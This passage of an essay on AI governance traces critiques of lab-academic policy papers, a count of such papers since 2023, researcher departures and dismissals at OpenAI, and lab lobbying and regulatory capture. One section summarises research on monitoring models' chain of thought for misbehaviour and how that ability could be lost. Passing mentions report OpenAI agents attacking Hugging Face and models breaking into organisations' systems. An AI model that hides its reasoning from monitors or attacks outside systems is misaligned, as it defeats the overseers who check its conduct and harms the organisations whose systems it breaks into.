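The second objection is that warnings about powerful AI make its developers look indispensable. A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is impressive, as critics of OpenAI pointed out about GPT-2. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that there is a commercial purpose behind talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. It notes that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

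The most detailed version of this objection comes from Heidy Khlaaf, who coauthored the 2020 report while at Adelard, a safety engineering consultancy. In 2022 Khlaaf worked with Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and others on a method for analysing the hazards of models that write code, which the evaluation paper cited as an example of risk assessment. By 2025 Khlaaf was at the AI Now Institute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accused AI labs and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they meant borrowing the language of safety engineering and changing its meaning.

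Their argument starts with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought technical experts should estimate the risks, but that in a democracy society should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers can then design to that limit. For example, at the strictest of four widely used safety levels, a protective system may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the times it is needed.

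Khlaaf and Myers West objected that nobody has made this democratic decision for AI, so the labs make it themselves. A lab may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. They also criticised Google DeepMind for proposing to use safety cases to set targets, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set.

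Some AI ethics researchers cited the regulation paper among works that confuse safety with a model's "capabilities" or "alignment". They argued that safety in engineering depends on how and where a system is used. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design, not the safety of vehicles in general. Shevlane and colleagues had argued almost the reverse, that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a setting that seems low-risk. A shop's chatbot might be harmless as a sales assistant but able to help a customer write malicious software. Regulators need both kinds of assessment, as Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged, although their paper dealt only with the model.

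The main example in Khlaaf and Myers West's paper is a danger that a test of dangerous capabilities can miss. They wrote that Israeli forces in Gaza used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. A mistranslation could get somebody killed, and harm caused by a model's poor performance is one of the problems the evaluation paper left out.

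Their criticism fits the labs' safety frameworks better than it fits the core papers. SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks also found that companies were poor at defining how much risk they would accept. The regulation paper, by contrast, called for governments to step in and said it was not its role to decide exactly which models the rules should cover. Khlaaf and Myers West were also too quick to call dangerous capabilities speculative, since models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

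Khlaaf had not abandoned the 2020 report's ideas, since much of the complaint is that the labs' promises are not verifiable claims.

### Who is left out

The 2020 report admitted that many kinds of people were missing from its workshop. It also noted that Western academics and technology company employees had written many of the existing ethical principles for AI, and that these principles might not represent the interests of humanity as a whole.

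In November 2023, researchers in AI safety met researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics at a Stanford workshop. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-organiser, emphasised the value of a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, a co-host, said that much work on AI safety notably omitted community advocacy groups, but that their precise role was still an open question.

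The objection is partly about who has the relevant knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even well-run model evaluations cannot prevent harm by themselves, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside the companies. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag suspicious claims. A laboratory test can measure the model's error rate, but claimants and caseworkers know whether anyone corrects the mistakes before a family loses its income.

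Ethics researchers in rich countries can also have blind spots. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and extinction nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to the global South. It cites Kenya, which had serious problems with misinformation before large language models existed.

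The regulation paper is open to this criticism. The institutions on its title page are American, British or Canadian, and none is a trade union or a civil rights group. One author, Divya Siddarth, came from the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology. The paper did call for a wider range of people to help write the standards, but the authors had already decided which risks the standards would cover.

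### The charge of ideology

The last objection concerns motives. In their 2023 statement, Gebru and colleagues called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), the researchers also linked the institute to a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this argument in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements are rooted in eugenics and motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argued, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can make a system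 safe if its uses are undefined. This engineering argument resembles Khlaaf's point about aircraft and does not depend on the historical claims.

Other writers have questioned the label. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether it is informative about the loosely connected beliefs it covers. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which also criticises how people discuss AGI, warned that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

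Some of the core papers' authors had ties to effective altruism, through the Centre for Effective Altruism or through Open Philanthropy, which was closely associated with the movement. These ties may help explain why they chose to study catastrophes. But their arguments don't depend on longtermism. The evaluation paper's threshold for extreme harm is tens of thousands of deaths, and a person who cares only about people alive today has good reason to want to prevent that.

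### Common ground

Some people on both sides think the division is a mistake. In 2023 Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is also safety research, and that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

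Several of the core papers' authors have worked on the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. David Krueger, who signed the 2020 report, helped write a joint agenda, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). It acknowledged past conflict between the groups but found significant overlap in what they wanted. It cited a 2020 paper by Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone on the history of the conflict. Whittlestone later signed both of the 2023 papers.

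Experts' own worries are also too varied to sort neatly into two camps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, then the centralisation of power with 24 percent and disinformation with 22 percent. Dangerous capabilities, the main subject of the 2023 papers, tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality.

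## Did lab staff stop coauthoring governance proposals after 2023?

Lab employees kept writing governance proposals with academics after the last of the four core papers came out in July 2023. At least three more such papers appeared in 2024, as many as in 2023. The number seems to have fallen after August 2024, but the fall is hard to measure, and some lab staff moved on to other kinds of joint work.

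The answer depends on what counts as a coauthored governance proposal. Under a simple rule, a paper must recommend steps to governments or set out policy options for them, and its title page must list at least one author at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (including Google DeepMind) and at least one at a university. All four core papers meet both conditions.

### The papers of 2023 and 2024

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), also from July 2023, also qualifies. It described four bodies that governments could help create. A commission would establish what experts agree on, much as the UN's climate panel does. A standards organisation would set safety rules and perhaps check compliance, a partnership would give underserved societies access to advanced AI, and a joint project would do safety research. Four of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind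 or OpenAI. A fifth, Gillian Hadfield, was an independent contractor for OpenAI, which the regulation paper of the same month does not mention.

Five of the 19 authors of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) listed OpenAI as an affiliation. They argued that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can keep chips from particular buyers, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. They discussed an international registry of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies, and hardware that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed. They chose not to prescribe specific policies and wrote that they differed significantly over which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, but they recommended safeguards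 such as excluding small-scale computing from regulation.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024) proposed ways for developers to report safety-critical information to governments, industry and civil society. Two of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Noam Kolt, the first author, listed the University of Toronto but did the work at Google DeepMind.

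The last clear case of lab staff coauthoring a governance proposal is *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024). Three of its 32 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. *Personhood credentials* proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer, such as a state tax office, would give each person at most one digital credential. The holder could then show a website that they had a credential without revealing which one. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so neither the issuer nor other websites could trace the person's activity. A forum could allow one verified account per person and keep out spammers it had banned. The paper encouraged governments to invest in trials, perhaps building on digital driving licences.

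Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to reveal more about their own systems, while the personhood credentials proposal would leave most of the setup to governments and websites. OpenAI had little reason to object to the credentials paper, which makes it weaker evidence that labs still tolerated proposals to regulate them.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a well-known paper from this period, doesn't qualify as a lab-academic collaboration because none of its 25 authors listed a lab affiliation. Jeff Clune did disclose a role as a senior adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined that company after the paper was written. The paper was first posted in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. It calls on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also calls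 on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to make developers give outside auditors deep access from the start of development.

This goes well beyond the regulation paper, which treats licensing cautiously. Having no lab employees as coauthors may have made that easier, since few people would want to sign a demand that their employer redirect a third of its research budget.

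### The papers of 2025 and 2026

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines what could go wrong when many AI agents interact, for instance if agents that set prices for rival companies learn to collude. It barely counts as a governance proposal, because most of it classifies risks and suggests research, but a section on governance covers liability for harm and restrictions on developing and deploying such systems. Seven of the 44 authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. An eighth, Akbir Khan, listed Anthropic but had done most of the work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report.

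*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had many more lab coauthors, 22 out of 41, but it doesn't count as a lab-coauthored governance proposal here because it makes recommendations to developers and none to governments. The January 2026 paper on auditing by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues doesn't count either. It has detailed recommendations for policymakers, but none of its 48 authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation.

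| Date | Paper | Lab authors | Proposes policy to governments? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues | 4 of 11 | Yes, as options | Yes |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | 5 of 19 | Yes, as options | Yes |
| April 2024 | Kolt and colleagues | 2 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | 0 of 25 | Yes | No |
| August 2024 | Adler and colleagues | 3 of 32 | Yes | Yes |
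| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues | 8 of 44 | In one section | Just |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | 22 of 41 | No | No |
| January 2026 | Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues | 0 of 48 | Yes | No |

### How far to trust the count

A stricter or looser rule for including papers changes the totals but not the general pattern. The strict version below excludes papers that mainly offer options or classify risks. The loose version also includes papers that give advice to companies and papers coauthored by people who advise a lab but don't work there.

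| Rule | 2018–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Main | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Loose | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. Suppose that such papers had kept appearing independently at the 2023–2024 rate of three a year. Two years would bring six on average, and the probability of seeing no more than one would be about 2 percent:

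e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6) ≈ 0.017

However, the list is a selection of prominent papers and not a census. A paper from 2023 has had three years to become well known, while one from autumn 2026 has had a few weeks. If the list includes only half of the recent papers, the expected number falls to three, and the probability of seeing no more than one rises to about 20 percent:

e⁻³ × (1 + 3) ≈ 0.199

Two recent documents could also raise the count for 2026 above zero. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside academics, but the list doesn't show who wrote the text. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Helen Toner and others, which might qualify if any of its authors worked at a lab.

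The count for the early years is probably too low as well. A 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Hadfield on cooperation between developers might qualify, because Hadfield had ties to both OpenAI and the University of Toronto. Still, 2023 and 2024 look unusually busy. One paper in the two years since is a sharp drop from that peak but close to the earlier pace of two well-known reports in five years.

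### From policy to technical work

Lab employees have kept writing with outsiders, but the subject has changed. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues is about monitoring models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought". When models misbehave, they often write about it there, and a second system can read the reasoning and flag signs of trouble. The researchers warned that developers could lose this ability, for example if further training makes the reasoning hard to read, or if new designs let models reason without words. They recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitoring got harder during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

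The three labs had 22 authors on this paper, compared with 13 on the evaluation paper. Five were from Anthropic, while only two people listing Anthropic signed any of the papers that pass the test. According to a note on the title page, the paper represents the authors' own views, but not necessarily their employers'. According to the regulation paper's note, its authors might disagree with parts of it. Dozens of people can agree more easily on a narrow technical recommendation than on licensing, which partly explains why rival labs could support this paper.

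Lab employees still ask governments to act, but they can do so in an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*. In late July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 people on its public list were anonymous, and a joint paper can't easily offer its authors that option.

### Brundage's departure

The end of the busy period coincides with staff changes at OpenAI. Eight people listed OpenAI as their affiliation on the 2024 papers about computing power and personhood credentials. Four of them, Brundage, Girish Sastry, Steven Adler and Cullen O'Keefe, signed the 2026 auditing paper without an OpenAI affiliation. If one of them had still worked there, the paper would have passed the test. Part of the decline therefore reflects people who left OpenAI but kept writing about governance.

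Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three reasons: a lack of time and freedom to publish on important topics, a wish to be less biased, and a sense of having done much of what the job allowed. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that Brundage found it hard to publish on everything that mattered. Brundage thought some company limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but concluded that "for me the constraints have become too much".

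This is good evidence that publication limits affected at least one prolific author. The person who said it also praised OpenAI in the same statement and encouraged others to work there, so resentment is an unlikely motive.

Concern about bias may matter just as much. Brundage wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of financial conflicts of interest, and that they often dismissed warnings about rapid progress as hype when a company made them. In 2018 a lab affiliation showed that an author knew the technology, but by 2024 it also gave readers a reason to distrust the author's advice. Brundage thought that some policy research was better done outside the companies, but that this was less often true of safety and security work. That view fits the shift towards technical papers.

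OpenAI also broke up Brundage's team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for more capable AI. The team's economic researchers moved under a new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. Obsolete's *End of an Era* described Brundage as one of the last of an old guard working on safety and governance at OpenAI. The teams Brundage led had published on frontier regulation and computing power, so OpenAI lost much of the group that had worked on joint papers.

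But Brundage's departure in October 2024 can't explain everything. The 2018 and 2020 reports each appeared about a year after their workshops, so the number of new projects may have begun to fall well before he left. His departure also explains little about Google DeepMind, whose staff signed policy papers in April 2024 and February 2025.

### Political and legal risk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024). Toner later voted to remove Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI employees still signed two joint papers in 2024, though neither was about OpenAI's own conduct.

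The legal stakes have also risen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites California's SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. The 2018 report was not about rules that already bound its authors' employers. If an employee now publishes an opinion on when a developer should stop training a model, legislators or opposing lawyers could quote it against the company. Companies would have reason to become more careful, but the evidence for this explanation is indirect, and legal risk was not among Brundage's reasons for leaving.

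The peer-review rule that arXiv adopted in October 2025 is an even weaker explanation. The auditing paper appeared there three months later, so the rule did not stop every large coalition from posting its work.

### Companies and governments as publishers

Labs now publish more of their own governance documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites safety frameworks or similar policies from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere and Magic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites *When AI Builds Itself*, from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. It also cites *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted on a personal website in September 2026.

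Joint papers probably became rarer because the labs have less need for outside coauthors. In 2018 OpenAI was a small non-profit, and well-known academics could help it get a hearing. Governments now seek out the leading labs' views. A company that publishes alone can also move faster and control the wording, but it loses coauthors who could object to a draft before it comes out. In-house policy teams alone can't explain the decline, because OpenAI's policy team helped write many of the joint papers.

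Government institutes now do some of the convening that university centres used to do. The 2025 monitoring paper had six coauthors from the UK's AI Security Institute, including joint first author Tomek Korbak. Another six worked at OpenAI, and two listed a university. The governments at Britain's 2023 AI summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. It reviews scientific evidence, so it does not replace a paper that argues for a particular law.

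Some of the people who might once have written such papers now work for governments. In 2025, for example, the US Senate was among the places where GovAI alumni went to work. Civil servants can influence policy directly but probably have less freedom to publish advice on what the government should do. This helps explain why an institute's staff would write a technical paper with labs but leave the policy recommendations to others.

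### The dismissals of October 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that they might have shared some material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals a week later, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

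The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

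Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, since people can break a confidentiality rule while doing work they consider important for safety.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang are almost certainly the people of the same names who signed the 2025 monitoring paper. Korbak and Balesni were its joint first authors, and Balesni later worked on the same subject at OpenAI. At the time of the paper, Korbak and Wang worked at the AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Neither Korbak nor Balesni signed the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, but a Jasmine Wang was one of its corresponding authors and did part of the work while at OpenAI. This may well be the same Wang, though the shared name and employer don't prove it.

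The dismissals came two years after the last clear case of a joint policy paper, so they can't have caused the decline. They could still discourage future collaboration, including on technical subjects. Lab employees who write with outsiders have to decide what they may show their coauthors, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three researchers did that was not allowed.

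## Whose policy agenda did these coalitions advance?

While joint papers became rarer, the labs kept giving legislators their views directly. These statements help check whose interests the papers served. A company that uses outside coauthors to promote its own interests should ask for similar things when it lobbies. If it asks for the opposite, the papers probably served somebody else, or its employees meant what they wrote and its executives disagreed.

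### Four possible answers

The coalitions may have advanced the agenda of the companies, governments' security agencies, the public, or the philanthropic safety community (the donors and research institutes that worry about catastrophic risks from AI). More than one answer could be partly right, but each leads us to expect something different.

| Whose agenda? | Proposals we would expect | Omissions we would expect | What the companies would do later |
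|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' | Steps that leading labs already take or can easily afford | Limits on products already on sale | Praise regulation in general but resist binding rules, unless these hold back rivals |
| The safety community's | Tests and restrictions aimed at catastrophe | Discrimination and working conditions | Drift away as the costs rise, while the outside authors ask for more |
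| Security agencies' | Protection against theft, tests for hacking and weapons, government access | Limits on military use | Cooperate with the agencies, mostly in secret |
| The public's | Steps that cost the labs something and that outsiders can check | Few, with reasons given | Support the same steps when they become law |

The papers fit the safety community's agenda best, apart from the 2020 report's work on bias and privacy. That report's request for detailed compute figures doesn't fit the companies' agenda well, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both declined to publish them. Security agencies would probably not have asked for the report's appendix on arms control, which discusses agreements to ban some military uses of AI.

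Two of the answers can also be true at once. In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support the ban because it is good for business. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The magazine Reason suggested that OpenAI's Sam Altman might be both, because his call for regulation could be altruistic and still give his company an advantage. In this theory the Baptists are sincere and the bootleggers still profit, so evidence that an author is sincere doesn't show who benefits.

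The fourth answer holds only if companies and the public can want the same rules. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) would disagree, arguing in *AI Policy for Whom?* that effective AI governance has to confront capitalist interests rather than accommodate them. But a company's owners also lose if its model causes a disaster, so some of their interests overlap with the public's. It is harder to settle who decides how much safety is enough.

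### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established companies welcome strict rules, such as a licence requirement, because newcomers find them harder to meet. Later researchers broadened the idea to include companies that obtain weak rules or none.

A company that wants to keep out rivals is likely to press for licensing, while one that wants to avoid regulation is likely to say that regulation is important but object to each specific requirement.

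*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a good law that a company lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that industry didn't influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much wider definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. It covers the process through which special interests affect any form of state intervention, which would include most successful lobbying.

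Under the narrower definition, a position paper could contribute to capture if it led officials to adopt rules that favoured the companies, but the paper itself cannot count as capture because it is not a policy.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Metcalf on three features that make AI especially susceptible: it changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf also describes the injustices that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them.

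The gap in knowledge is also the best reason to write joint papers. Officials who know they don't understand a technology turn to people who do, many of whom work for the companies. Metcalf's argument is therefore a good reason to examine such papers carefully, but a field can be susceptible to capture even if a given paper doesn't contribute to it.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees, most of them in the United States, included a congressional staffer, academics, grant-makers and think-tank experts. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered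 most.

The table below lists the six channels that came up most often. Wei and colleagues did not study joint papers, so the last column is only my suggestion of how each channel might apply to them.

| Channel | Interviews | How a joint paper might serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Decides which risks officials consider first |
| Advocacy | 13 | Gives lobbyists something respectable to cite |
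| Academic capture | 10 | Rewards academics whose views suit a company |
| Information management | 9 | Lets a company choose which facts its coauthors see |
| Status | 7 | Draws on the prestige of people who build the models |
| Media capture | 7 | Little direct connection |

One interviewee said that companies hold workshops for policymakers that present certain harms as the ones that matter. Another said that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' commitments to the White House, in effect set the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies' privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques are also a means of influencing the law. One of their examples is federated learning, which the 2020 report recommended as a privacy tool.

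Academic capture can happen without anyone changing their mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". It would then be very hard to tell from a paper's author list whether it advanced the companies' agenda or the safety community's.

Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The former staffer described a middle case, where a large company wants the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 is consistent with this, because several labs had already published the kind of safety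 framework it requires.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy, though many worried about their influence. The United States was not yet enforcing any regulations specific to general-purpose AI, so there was little for companies to capture other than the policy debate.

The study had a small, non-random sample, and Wei and colleagues deliberately left out ways that industry's influence might benefit the public. Because they gave interviewees a list of channels, the counts show how many people found each one important, but not how much it changed policy. The interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say when an outcome goes against the public interest. The field is also small enough that the study's acknowledgements thank Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the regulation paper.

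The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This suggests that such behaviour is common, but finding a pattern in an article doesn't establish that a company changed the outcome, or that the change was bad for the public.

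### OpenAI in Brussels

The most detailed record of a lab's lobbying comes from documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. The employees were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which carries strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

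In a seven-page white paper sent to officials in September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for permission to make quick safety updates without a long official assessment, and for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

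The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. It placed lighter duties on "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI said it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to reduce the burden on large providers, so it is hard to know how much difference OpenAI made. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

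Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build it. But "Frontier AI Regulation," a July 2023 paper co-written by employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that governments also had to regulate how models are developed.

A company could defend both positions by saying that GPT-3 was harmless enough and a future model might not be. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute considered this argument a trick. "There's always a qualifier," she said of OpenAI's calls for regulation, such as a threshold that excludes everything the company already sells. The regulation paper has the same qualifier, since it is mainly about the next generation of models, but people who care mainly about catastrophe would also have focused on future models.

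California's SB 1047 is a better test because it covered only very large models and addressed catastrophic risks, so companies could not object that it was aimed at the products of 2022. Some of the largest AI companies still opposed it, though they may have had good objections to its details.

Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite a finding that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Some investors opposed regulation more openly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that year that it would donate to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

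### Altman before the Senate

In May 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, whether the tools his company was creating should need a licence. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, and he said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a new agency. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that he had in mind an agency that could also "take that license away". IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed, saying that existing regulators should deal with particular uses of AI and that only some tools might need a licence.

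Altman returned two years later, on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman said it "would be disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as opposition to making developers vet their systems before release. That slightly overstates his answer, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and a developer can test a model without needing permission to release it. Altman was also nervous about setting standards too early, but he told another senator that self-regulation was not sufficient.

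Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, changed his position too. In 2023 he compared a licence for AI to a driving licence, which a reckless driver can lose. At the 2025 hearing he warned against "pre-approval requirements".

| What the papers asked for | What a lab told officials or the press | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models (July 2023) | OpenAI, 2022: such models should not be high-risk by default | Poorly, though OpenAI later supported a separate category |
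| Licensing, but only for the riskiest activities (July 2023) | Altman, 2023: license efforts above a certain scale | Altman was more enthusiastic |
| The same | Altman, 2025: prior approval would be disastrous | Poorly |
| Safety standards written with outside experts (July 2023) | Altman, 2025: industry should work them out, and government can then adopt them | Partly |
| Outside scrutiny of risk assessments (2020, 2023) | Altman, 2023: independent experts should validate OpenAI's approach | Well, but he was describing a voluntary practice |

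The last row comes from Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which gives the Alignment Research Center's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4 as an example.

Altman told the Senate that his position had changed because, as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, on thezvi's blog, guesses instead that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The mood had changed. Graham had earlier wanted an agency that could put a company out of business, while Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, wanted to remove barriers to AI.

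Stigler's version of capture fits this record badly. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep out rivals, it should have wanted it even more in 2025, when it had more rivals. The other version fits better, because Altman supported licensing when nobody had a bill ready and opposed prior approval when opposing it was popular. Someone who had sincerely changed his mind could have said the same things, but it is unlikely that Smith independently reached the same conclusion at the same time.

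### Cooperation with security agencies

The labs have been more willing to cooperate with the government on security. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6. In September he confirmed that the administration had also reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. He told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it." He added that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important.

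In practice, the company accepted something close to the prior approval that Altman had called disastrous. The security hypothesis predicts both this and the secrecy of the review framework. But it explains how governments used the idea of testing models better than it explains the papers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted academics and consumer representatives to help write the standards, and a security agency has little reason to include either group.

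### Employees and executives

The testimony also shows lab staff and their employer disagreeing. In May 2023 Altman supported licensing more strongly than did the paper his employees helped lead two months later. By May 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before release, although that paper had given reasons for requiring permission even before training. Two of its OpenAI authors had left the company by then.

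If OpenAI had dictated the paper, we would expect it to match the company's positions more closely. The mismatch suggests that OpenAI's policy staff had real freedom in 2023, but also that their views did not bind the company, so officials who took the paper as a sign of what OpenAI would accept were mistaken.

One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some people in industry genuinely support regulation, but that more self-interested colleagues can co-opt their positions "accidentally or purposely". An executive who wants to look responsible can point to the policy team's paper while the company's lobbyists work against a bill.

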